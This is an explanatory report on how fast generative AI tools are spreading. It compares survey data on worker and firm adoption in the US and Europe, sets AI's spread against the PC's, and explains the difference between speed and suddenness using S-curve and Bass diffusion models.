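# Fast but ordinary: how AI tools spread into everyday use, why many expect a sudden transformation, and how to plan for rapid adoption

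## Speed and suddenness as separate questions

A technology can spread fast and still feel ordinary. On this view, artificial intelligence (AI) tools that write text, answer questions or produce computer code can enter most people's routines within a few years, and nobody will be able to name the month in which life changed.

Much public talk about AI assumes otherwise and focuses on a future threshold, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has several competing definitions but usually refers to a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In this view, either the threshold is near and everything will change when somebody crosses it, or it is far off and little will change soon. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, frames the matter as a single question, whether AI is "normal", and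 traces the most urgent disagreements over AI policy to it.

Speed and suddenness are separate questions. Speed concerns how many years it takes to get from a tool's first users to most of its eventual users. Suddenness concerns whether the effects arrive as a break, a point that one could date and after which the earlier trend is no longer a guide to what comes next. "Gradual" here means without a break, so a gradual change can still be fast.

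In debates about AI "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, many researchers have for years said "slow" when they meant "smooth". The researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff in 2018 as one in which the economy doubles its output over four years before it first doubles within one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this "still extremely rapid by historical standards" in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, perhaps six times the world economy's recent rate. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the writer Raemon objected that policymakers would hear "slow" and assume they had more time. Raemon argued that a smooth takeoff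 may well finish at an earlier date, because AI contributes to AI development throughout instead of only near the end.

Rapid adoption can do harm even without a sudden change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a much sharper acceleration than the spread of present tools, but two of its points apply here too. The costs of moving workers between industries may rise when the move happens faster, as some economists argue happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing (the "China Shock"). Regulators, courts and legislatures may also fall behind. The paper presents both effects as plausible but does not measure them.

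### Four combinations

Two answers to each question make four cells.

| | Effects build up without a break | Effects arrive as a break |
|---|---|---|
| **Use spreads slowly** | Normal-technology view | Slow uptake, then a rupture |
| **Use spreads fast** | Fast-but-ordinary view | Sudden-transformation view |

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI's large effects will take decades, as electricity's did. The sudden-transformation view is that AI will bring an abrupt break, usually because AI systems speed up AI research. Its best-known statement is the scenario *AI 2027*. The fast-but-ordinary view is that capable tools spread within a few years, while their effects accumulate without a sudden break.

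Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes close to this last position in his essay "The Gentle Singularity". So does *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which describes AI as the latest in a series of computing revolutions, after the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone, each of which spread faster than the one before. Its evidence of speed is mostly user numbers, which reached hundreds of millions within a few years but don't measure how much people use the tools.

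*AI 2027* is in the right-hand column because it predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI systems fully automate AI research, and that anyone still extrapolating from the years before would then go badly wrong. It does not predict a leap from one day to the next. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk essay that members of both camps wrote together, describes the progress the *AI 2027* camp expects as "continuous, but rapid". Until something like full automation of AI research happens, the two camps have much the same expectations. Both agree in the essay that AI will behave as a normal technology before "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. A few uneventful years would therefore do little to show which camp is right.

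Slow uptake followed by a rupture has no well-known advocate, but it could happen in at least two ways. Sarma and colleagues describe rapid capability gains inside laboratories with slow diffusion outside them. In that case, outsiders would see little until a company decided to release what it had. A dangerous capability, such as one for cyberattacks, could also matter a great deal while very few people had it.

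Sudden change could also come through politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) separates a technological threshold from a social discontinuity, which people may bring about just because they expect the threshold. He lists mechanisms that writers of gradual scenarios tend to leave out: movements and counter-movements, early choices that become hard to reverse, and resistance from people who feel pushed. A wave of strikes or a hurried ban could make one year very different from the last, even if most workplaces had barely changed. Jedlička argues from mechanisms, and nobody knows how likely such a rupture is. His criticism also applies to the fast-but-ordinary view, since politics could change abruptly even if the number of users grows smoothly.

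Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the lower-left cell on other grounds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that people who look for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* risk ending up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because the two rest on different accounts of cause and effect. The warning is fair for anyone who takes the speed from one view and the reassurance from the other. But the fast-but-ordinary view is compatible with nearly all of their causal account, in which AI changes society through use and through the slow rearrangement of work around it. It differs on how long the early stages take. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed, and whether they are right depends a good deal on which stage one measures.

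### From capability to effect

Six links connect a model in a laboratory to a changed society: capability, product, access, adoption, intensity of use and effect. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay has four stages (invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion), and Sarma and colleagues have three (capability, deployment, transformation). The six-link chain separates some things that people regularly confuse, above all having a tool and using it.

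An AI coding assistant starts as a *capability*, such as repairing a fault in a program. A capability is what an AI model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Researchers measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Both camps in the Asterisk essay thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, including SWE-Bench, a collection of real software faults. Narayanan and Kapoor added that a model could do this and still be unable to replace software engineers.

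A language model is of little use to a programmer until a company builds it into a product, such as an editor that reads the programmer's files, proposes changes and runs the result. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, uses the same example and describes four stages: language models, AI code editors, individuals making simple apps with those editors, and finally a world of highly personalised software.

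*Access* means that people can get the product at a price they can afford. This link used to be slow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes how households came to the internet in the 1990s. They waited for computers to get cheaper, tried the web at work or at a friend's house, and learned as connections improved. A new coding assistant is available to its whole market on the day of release, so every programmer who hears of it has to decide at once whether to try it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is one reason AI feels so much faster than earlier technologies, even if the later links have hardly sped up.

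*Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the tool, and the adoption rate is the share who do. A programmer working alone can adopt a coding assistant in an afternoon, but a bank with security reviewers needs longer. A review in Jotwell applies Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme to law, separating the step of building a better research tool on a new language model from the step of persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt it.

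Adopters differ in *intensity of use*. A programmer who asks the assistant for a forgotten command once a month and a colleague who gives it most of the day's coding count equally in the adoption rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. *Diffusion* is the social process by which adoption and intensity of use both rise across a population.

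The last link is the *effect* on society, such as more or better software, different jobs, lower prices and new kinds of failure. Heavy use does not automatically produce these effects. Sarma and colleagues report a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up by 20%. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% is no guide to the effect of current ones. The mismatch between belief and measurement is the more durable finding, because so much of the evidence about AI at work comes from asking people whether it helps.

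Later links in the chain also affect earlier ones. Steve Newman's essay *Lab vs. Life* explains the normal-technology view largely by arguing that developers can improve the early links only with what they learn from the later ones. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars needed about twenty years of trials on real roads. Newman notes that people who expect fast progress argue that coding is closer to chess. Their argument has some force, because a computer can check much of a program without waiting for a customer.

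Forecasters who pick different links can seem to contradict each other when they could both be right. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045.

### Why a smooth curve can look like a jump

Adoption rates usually trace an S-curve over time: slow, then fast, then level. The simplest formula for one is the logistic function:

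a(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here a(t) is the share of people who have adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling, the share who will ever adopt. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half of K, and r sets how steep the curve is. The term exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than the 1 beside it, so adoption multiplies by nearly the same factor every year. Long after the midpoint, the term shrinks towards zero and a(t) settles at K. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r, which is a little over four years when r is 1 per year and 44 years when r is 0.1. Changing r changes the speed of adoption, but the curve has no breaks at either speed.

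Take an invented tool with a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint in year 5 and r equal to 1:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate (%) | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 40.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

Adoption never rises by more than 1.7 percentage points in a month, but somebody who looks only in year 2 and again in year 6 sees a tool that few people used become one that most people use, and will reasonably ask what changed in between. K, r and t0 stayed the same throughout. If there had been a real break, the monthly figures would also show a jump, or no single set of values would fit both the years before it and the years after.

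Early adoption data show the growth factor but very little about where growth will stop. While adoption is low, a curve with a ceiling of 20% can be almost identical to one with a ceiling of 80%, given suitable midpoints.

A set of personal notes, *step changes from steady progress*, applies similar reasoning to capability and reaches a less comfortable conclusion. When a steadily improving machine competes with a fixed rival, the rival wins nearly every contest until the two are close, then loses its lead over a narrow range of further improvement. Engines improved by roughly 20% a decade for 200 years, yet horses kept their work through the first 120, during which engines improved almost ninefold. People who judge by the period when the rival keeps winning assume that the rest of the change will take as long. But the last stretch can be short enough to feel sudden to whoever is being overtaken,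 even when the engineering progress is steady.

The steps between better AI methods and economic change can happen at different speeds. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but deny that the economy would change just as suddenly as a result. A company can replace its coding assistant with a far better one overnight, and every subscriber will have it by morning. It takes longer for subscribers to give it harder work and for firms to reorganise teams around it.

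## How widely and how much people use AI tools

### The United States, quarter by quarter

The best evidence on how fast AI tools have spread comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Since August 2024, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have used it to ask about 5,000 people each quarter about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. According to their 2024 paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the polling company Qualtrics invites members of a panel of about 15 million, choosing them so that the sample resembles the population in age, sex, education and income. Qualtrics drops anyone who rushes or won't promise to answer thoughtfully, and the economists weight the remaining answers to correct the imbalances that are left.

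An online panel leaves out people who are never online, and its members may be keener on new software than other people. Bick and colleagues checked for this by asking a different online panel the same questions in December 2024, and by comparing their ChatGPT figures with those from surveys that reach people without internet access. The results were close in both cases.

The surveys begin by defining generative AI and naming a few products, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and then ask people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They also ask about days and hours of use in the past week to measure how much people use it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call their estimates in *Mind the Gap* a lower bound because people may not count AI that they never chose to open, such as the summaries above search results.

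In August 2026, 60.8% of working-age adults used generative AI and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Workers used it for 5.3% of all working hours, a total that includes the hours of people who never use it, and reported time savings equal to 2.1% of all hours. Private use is more common than use at work, at 54.8% of adults in May 2026 according to Bick and colleagues.

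The August figure for work was lower than the previous one. The table's figures for earlier quarters come from the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the last comes from the tracker.

| Quarter | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI for work (%) | 33.3 | 31.0 | 32.7 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 45.2 | 40.5 |

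The fall of 4.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly three quarters of respondents in 2024 had jobs, so each figure is based on perhaps 3,600 people. If they were a simple random sample, the difference between two quarterly figures would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and weighting might raise that to 1.5. The fall is about three times as large. Summer holidays don't explain it either, because work use rose between May and August in 2025.

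If AI use at work had reached its ceiling, it would have levelled off rather than fallen. A fall of this size would mean that about one in ten of May's users gave up AI at work within three months, which the other figures make hard to believe. People who give up a tool are mostly light users, so hours should have fallen proportionally less than the number of users. Instead, AI's share of working hours fell by more, about a sixth, from the 6.3% that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog gives for the second quarter to 5.3%. The share of hours saved barely moved, from 2.2% to 2.1%. Use for any purpose slipped only slightly from the 62% that the economists report for May in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a change within the range of chance.

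A change in who answered, or in how the economists processed the answers, would fit this irregular pattern better. The tracker includes no explanation, so this is a guess, and a real slowdown remains possible. The August figures alone show a steady but modest rise, from 33.3% to 37.4% to 40.5%. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* collects several American surveys of AI use at work, including one by Hartley and co-authors that shows a decrease and one by Gallup that shows continued growth. Another two or three quarters of data should make the trend much clearer.

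The economists have revised their own figures by this much before. In the first version of their paper, from September 2024, they reported that 39% of adults used generative AI that August, which newspapers rounded to 40%. In the October 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues gave 45% for late 2024. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) also implies about 45% for August 2024, since it reported 54.6% for August 2025 and a rise of 10 points in a year. People had answered the questions long before, so the difference must come from whom the economists included, how they weighted the answers, or what they counted as use. The estimate for use at work in August 2024 also rose, from about 28% to 33.3%. Growth is best measured within the revised figures, which show a rise of 16 points in two years. Subtracting the original 39% from the latest 60.8% gives 22 points,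 but about a quarter of that comes from the revision.

### Other surveys of workers

Gallup's figures for the United States agree with these on how many workers have used AI but not on how many use it regularly. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports on a two-year study that Gallup ran with two non-profit organisations. The study found that 54% of employees had not used AI at work, so 46% had, close to the 45.2% in the Real-Time Population Survey for May. But only 28% said they used it at least weekly, whereas 39.2% in the Real-Time Population Survey had used it for work in the past week. Someone who uses AI only occasionally may still have used it in the past week. That difference in wording can explain some of the gap, though 11 points seems too large for wording alone.

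European figures vary more widely. The European Central Bank (ECB) surveys about 20,000 people each month in 11 euro area countries. An August study by ECB economists found that 26% of workers used AI for their jobs in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). In November the ECB published Meyer's *AI, jobs and prices* (2026), whose figures look lower. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) explains that 44% of workers used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily, while the 52% also includes people who use it less often. The weekly and daily figures date from August 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, so the lower numbers do not reflect a fall in adoption between the two publications.

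The same workers expected only 46% of people in their sector to be using AI in five years, which is less than the share of them who already reported using it. Either people underestimate how much their colleagues use AI, or the ECB's respondents are unusually keen on it.

There is some reason to doubt the respondents' answers. In January and February 2026, *Mind the Gap* surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries, using the Real-Time Population Survey's questions. It found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 36% in the United Kingdom and 26% in Italy. The average across the six European countries was 32%. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) gives a similar figure, 30%. The surveys also disagree about growth. *Mind the Gap* found rises of 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France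 and Italy between mid-2025 and early 2026, while the ECB's figure rose by 11 points from one year to the next. The ECB asked about AI in general and *Mind the Gap* only about generative AI, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference, because most people mean chatbots when they say AI.

*Mind the Gap* is the better source for comparing countries because it used the same questions everywhere in the same weeks. The one survey that covers both Europeans and Americans finds Europeans well behind, although comparing the ECB's 44% weekly use with the American 39.2% would suggest the opposite. The gap is larger in hours of use than in the share of people who use AI. Americans spent 5.2% of their working hours with AI in early 2026, roughly double the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple that in Germany, France and Italy. Differences in occupations,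 industries, firm sizes and the workers themselves account for about 55% of the average gap in adoption. Adding whether employers encourage staff to use AI accounts statistically for nearly all of it, although employers may encourage AI use partly because it is already common among their staff.

Estimates of AI use are much lower and much less certain outside rich countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that more than 50% of people use AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If that is right, much of the world is still near the start of the S-curve, while the United States is in the middle or upper part.

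### Why counts of firms range from a fifth to three quarters

Estimates from firm surveys vary even more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI between 17% and 20%. Another Census Bureau paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, gets 32% from the Bureau's survey by giving large firms more weight. For the euro area, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, puts the share at about 70%. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares three American surveys, one of which found that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that has adopted AI.

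| Source | Firms and date | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US employers of all sizes, December 2025 to May 2026 | Firms using AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US employers of all sizes, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, with each firm weighted by its employees | 32% |
| Bick and colleagues, from Eurostat data | EU firms with at least 10 employees, early 2025 | Firms using any of eight listed AI technologies | 20% |
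| Ferrando and colleagues | About 6,000 euro area firms, June and December 2025 | Firms reporting any degree of use | About 70% |
| Allen | Senior leaders of US firms, November 2025 | Share of the labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

Allen thinks that most of the variation among the American figures comes from which firms the surveys sample and whether they count firms or workers. In a hypothetical economy, nine firms have 10 employees each, one has 210, and only the large one uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 70% of workers are at a firm that does. If a third of the large firm's staff use it, that is 23% of all workers. In real economies, too, most firms are small and large firms adopt AI more often. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives a rate of about 37% for businesses with at least 250 employees, roughly double the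 overall figure.

The wording of the question matters nearly as much. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share saying yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. He notes that this wording covers a business that needs AI to make what it sells, but arguably leaves out one that has only automated its customer service. The Bureau then widened the question to "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, and by the end of the year the rate was about 18%. The new wording surely accounts for most of that jump. In Europe, where Eurostat asks about both kinds of use, *Mind the Gap* found that firms using AI for any purpose outnumber those using it in production by five to one.

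Some surveys also count much lighter use. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that only 7% of firms in the ECB's survey described their use of AI as significant, so about nine in ten adopters are experimenting or using it lightly. A manager at such a firm could easily answer no when the Census Bureau asks about AI use in the last two weeks.

Managers may also not know that their employees use AI, since anyone can open a chatbot in a browser without telling them. Allen lists this difference in knowledge among the possible reasons why worker and firm surveys disagree. Workers may not know the full extent of AI use either, because software can use AI where they can't see it. When Gallup asked American employees in the second quarter of 2026 whether their organisation had integrated AI tools, 47% said yes, up from 41% a quarter earlier, according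 to Human Progress' *Organizational AI Adoption Increases Significantly*. This survey also counts workers, so big employers dominate the results.

These surveys give little sign that the number of firms using AI is about to surge. In early 2025, the share of American firms planning to use AI within six months predicted mid-year adoption well. Later, over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the actual rate stayed at or just under that level. Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reports a survey of senior executives in seven countries, conducted between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years, and in most of the countries firms expected their use of generative AI to decline. Executives may not be good at predicting their own staff's habits, but if they are right, further growth will have to come from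 heavier use at firms that already have AI.

### From users to hours to productivity

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor used the survey's first results to argue that adoption rates exaggerate the speed of change. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours and a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

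Much of the shrinkage happens before productivity is considered. The 40% includes people who use AI only at home. The first estimates for work, given in an extract on the website Digital Scholarship, were that about 28% of workers used it for their jobs, 24.1% had done so in the past week and 10.9% used it daily. In late 2024, about two thirds of users spent less than an hour with AI on the days they used it. Suppose that 24% of workers use it for half an hour on three days of a 40-hour week. Each of them spends 1.5 hours with it, or 3.75% of the week, which averages out to 0.9% of working hours across all workers. The published range is so wide largely because people report their time in broad bands, such as 15 to 59 minutes, rather than exact amounts.

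The productivity range is exactly a quarter of the range for hours, so the calculation assumes that people get 25% more done in an hour with AI than without it. If 1,000 people work a total of 40,000 hours a week, AI would assist with 200 to 1,400 of those hours. The extra output would equal another 50 to 350 hours of work, or 0.125% to 0.875% of the total.

With the August 2026 share of 5.3% of hours, the same assumption gives a gain of 1.3%. Workers' own estimates imply a larger gain. They think AI saves them 2.1% of all hours, or about 24 minutes of extra work for each hour they use it. In 2024, Bick and colleagues' model of the economy converted savings of 1.4% of hours into a potential productivity gain of 1.1%. At the same ratio, the potential gain from today's savings would be a little over 1.6%. This is a one-time rise in the level of output, spread over the years since ChatGPT's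 release, not an addition to growth every year. The estimate also depends on workers using the saved time productively and judging the saving correctly. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged it.

The ECB's respondents report even larger time savings. Human Progress' *AI Use Reaches a Majority of Workers in Europe* quotes the bank's economists, who found that the median user saves three hours a week, about 7.7% of median working time, and that a small number of users report very large gains. Those gains pull the average above the median, so the European average is probably higher than 7.7%. In the United States, dividing the 2.1% saving among the 40.5% who use AI at work gives an average of about 5% per user. *Mind the Gap* finds that Europeans use AI less than Americans do, so it would be strange for them to save so much more time, which is another reason to treat the ECB's sample with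 caution.

Most of the growth in hours spent using AI has come from new users. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of American workers using AI for work rose by about 36%, while AI's share of working hours rose by a little over half, from 4.1% to 6.3%. Hours per user therefore rose by about an eighth. Newcomers probably use AI less than early users do, which would mean that early users increased their hours by more than an eighth. Most jobs still involve little AI use, a pattern the economists call "widespread but shallow".

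### Has AI spread faster than the PC and the internet?

Bick and colleagues designed their survey partly to compare the spread of AI with that of the PC. They copied the wording of a government survey that asked American workers in October 1984, three years after IBM released its PC, whether they directly used a computer for their jobs. 25% said yes. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% of workers used generative AI, by the estimates of the time, so the two had spread at about the same pace at work. When use at home is included, AI spread much faster, reaching about 40% of adults within two years, while the PC reached 20% within three. AI also spread faster than the internet, though the historical data on the internet don't separate use at work from use at home.

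AI's lead over the PC at work has since grown. According to the tracker, about 44% of workers used generative AI, which reached that level in a third of the time personal computers took. That figure predates the fall in August 2026, and using 40.5% instead would shrink the lead but not remove it. The 1984 survey question may also overstate PC use, because it covered any computer, including terminals connected to mainframes that firms had bought long before 1981.

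Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing AI adoption with PC adoption ignores price and intensity of use. Anyone can open a chatbot for free, but a household in the 1980s had to spend a large sum on a PC, so buying one was evidence that the owner meant to use it. They write that, depending on the measure, AI adoption may have been much slower than PC adoption.

They and the economists largely agree on the facts about price. Bick and colleagues suggest that AI spread quickly because it needs no new hardware, no modem and no technical skill. This explains the speed, which, though real, doesn't prove that AI is more useful than the PC was. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, expects AI to spread especially fast for the reasons Bick and colleagues give. He cites calculations by Asirvathan, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) indicating that general-purpose technologies, those used across most of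 the economy, have been spreading faster in recent decades.

The more damaging part of the objection concerns how many hours people use each technology. The 1984 question had only a yes or no answer, so hours can't be compared directly. AI took up 5.3% of all working hours in August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. Computers would have matched that share in 1984 if the 25% of workers who used them did so for 21% of their working time, or about eight and a half hours a week. Many early users were secretaries and other administrative staff, and many of them must have spent more time than that at a keyboard. The PC may well have accounted for a larger share of working hours than AI did at the same age.

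The evidence supports the claim that more people have started using AI, and sooner, than did with the PC or the internet. Most also keep using it, with nearly 90% of users doing so every week, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. For a school or an employer deciding what to allow, the number of people using AI is the relevant measure, whatever the tool cost. An economist who wants to know how much AI has changed work needs to know how many hours people spend using it, and nobody has shown that AI is spreading faster than the PC did by that measure.

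## Why individuals take up AI tools quickly

A person can start using a chatbot without buying a machine, taking a course or asking anyone's permission. This explains much of why AI gained users sooner than the PC did, however the two compare in working hours.

### What makes it easy to start

Most people in rich countries already owned a phone or laptop they could use for ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with electricity, which reached American farms more than 30 years after it reached the cities. Most American homes didn't have a PC until 20 years after the first mass-market model appeared in 1981. The report also attributes AI's rapid adoption partly to its usefulness, but Anthropic sells AI models, so that claim deserves some caution.

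Free access also helps AI tools spread, because people can try one before deciding whether it is any good. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont. Of those who used AI, 88% relied on the free version of ChatGPT and only 11.4% paid for any AI service. The college offered free access to Microsoft's Copilot, but only 10% of students knew about it, so the offer can't have done much to spread use. Paying is even rarer among the general public. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of more than 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen.

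Chatbots are also easy to start using because they accept plain language. Early PC users had to learn commands first, whereas a chatbot user can type a question much as they would ask a colleague. Using a chatbot well is harder, because people still have to learn which tasks it does badly and when to distrust its answers.

AI also reaches people through software they already use. Axios describes millions of people encountering it passively or unknowingly in search summaries, customer-service bots and app features. People don't choose to adopt AI by glancing at a search summary, but they do choose to use some other features. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, describes an Uber Eats feature that fills a shopping basket from a photo of a handwritten list. Uber's chief executive told analysts that these baskets are about twice the average size. The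 feature may not make anyone buy more, since people with long lists are the most likely to photograph them, but it does get people using AI without a new app or account.

Contractor and Reyes suggest another cause: people adopt AI fastest where it combines the functions of several separate tools. Before ChatGPT, a student might use Chegg for homework help, Grammarly for proofreading, Khan Academy for explanations, SparkNotes for summaries and Stack Overflow for code. A chatbot can do some version of all this in one window. Contractor and Reyes think the idea may also apply to industries that rely on many specialised tools. It is plausible, but they did not test it. A test would have to compare people who previously used many tools with people who needed only one.

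### Students at an elite college

Contractor and Reyes emailed all of Middlebury's 2,760 students between December 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 739 began the survey and 634 reached the questions about AI. They weighted the answers to match the mix of majors in the college's records and found that 82.5% of students used generative AI for academic work, up from less than 10% before spring 2023. About 37% used it at least a few times a week, while 23.5% used it only a few times a semester.

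Nearly three quarters of the students did not take part, and those who liked AI may have been more likely to respond. However, a separate survey of 1,026 students by the student newspaper in spring 2025 found a similar rate, 85.2%. Surveys of Harvard students, American college students and British undergraduates found rates of 85% to 88%, so the high rate is not unique to Middlebury. The dates when students started using AI are less certain because they had to recall them.

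Contractor and Reyes contrast this growth with the S-curves that most technologies follow. But a steep enough S-curve would show the same rise.

Students are a special case, partly because much of their work consists of reading, writing and understanding explanations, which chatbots handle well. Explaining concepts was the most common use at Middlebury, reported by 80.3% of AI users, followed by summarising texts at 74%. Only 23.5% said they used AI to write essays, though some may have been reluctant to admit it. Students can also change how they do an assignment without waiting for colleagues to change anything, and their mistakes seldom harm a customer or a patient. Age matters as well. In early 2025, 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of all adults.

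Even within one college, Middlebury, adoption of AI tools ranged from 87.4% among natural science majors to 53.8% among literature majors, although students had access to much the same devices and chatbots at much the same prices. The difference probably comes from how useful the tools were in each subject, or from what people in that subject considered acceptable.

### Hearing about a tool and seeing others use it

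The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969, separates two reasons why people adopt something new. Some respond to an outside influence, such as an advertisement or a news story, and others imitate people who have already adopted. With a(t) as the share who have adopted by time t and K as the ceiling, the model is

da/dt = (p + q × a/K) × (K − a)

The left-hand side is the speed at which adoption grows. On the right, K − a is the share of people who will adopt but haven't yet. Their yearly rate of adoption from outside influence is p, while q sets the strength of imitation, whose effect grows with the proportion of eventual adopters who already use the tool. If p is zero and a few people have already started, the model gives the logistic S-curve, with r equal to q.

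If 1,000 people will all adopt eventually, with p at 0.02 and q at 0.4, then 20 adopt in the first year, when there are no users to imitate and only p applies. In the second year, each of the other 980 has a chance of 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.028, of adopting, which adds 27 more. The table shows the total number of adopters after each year, calculated one year at a time, for this case and for higher values of p and q.

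| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02, q = 0.4 | 20 | 47 | 85 | 134 | 198 | 277 | 372 | 478 |
| p = 0.10, q = 0.4 | 100 | 226 | 373 | 530 | 676 | 796 | 882 | 935 |
| p = 0.02, q = 0.8 | 20 | 55 | 116 | 216 | 367 | 565 | 770 | 916 |
| p = 0.10, q = 0.8 | 100 | 262 | 490 | 741 | 921 | 987 | 999 | 1,000 |

Raising p speeds up adoption from the first year and moves the halfway point from year 9 to year 4. Doubling q changes nothing in the first year but makes the middle of the curve much steeper, with 205 people adopting in year 7.

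AI features in existing software raise p, because people see them whether or not anyone nearby uses them. A tool that replaces several others mainly raises q, because someone who uses it for summaries, emails and code gives colleagues more chances to see it work. Owning a suitable device, having free access and being able to use plain language raise both, because they make a person who hears about a chatbot from an advertisement or a friend more likely to try it the same day.

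The Middlebury survey contains some signs that students imitate one another. Students guessed on average that 65.2% of their fellow students regularly used AI for schoolwork, slightly more than the true figure of 61.6%. Groups with more users guessed higher, as one would expect if people judge by those around them. Some students also complained that bans put honest students at a disadvantage to those who secretly broke the rules. That pressure could make people adopt a tool they don't much like. But students in the same group also do similar work, so they may have taken up AI for the same reasons without copying one another.

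Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, object that older models of this kind suit AI poorly, because AI develops quickly and related technologies speed its growth. In the table, someone who adopts in year 5 gets the same tool as someone who adopted in year 1. Real chatbots improved greatly over a few years, which probably raised p, q and the ceiling. Roman and Bertolotti also cite Phillips's study of an American higher-education institution, in which AI adoption outpaced classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. The Bass model is more useful for distinguishing the causes of adoption than for predicting how many users AI will have in a given year.

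### How use spreads from one task to another

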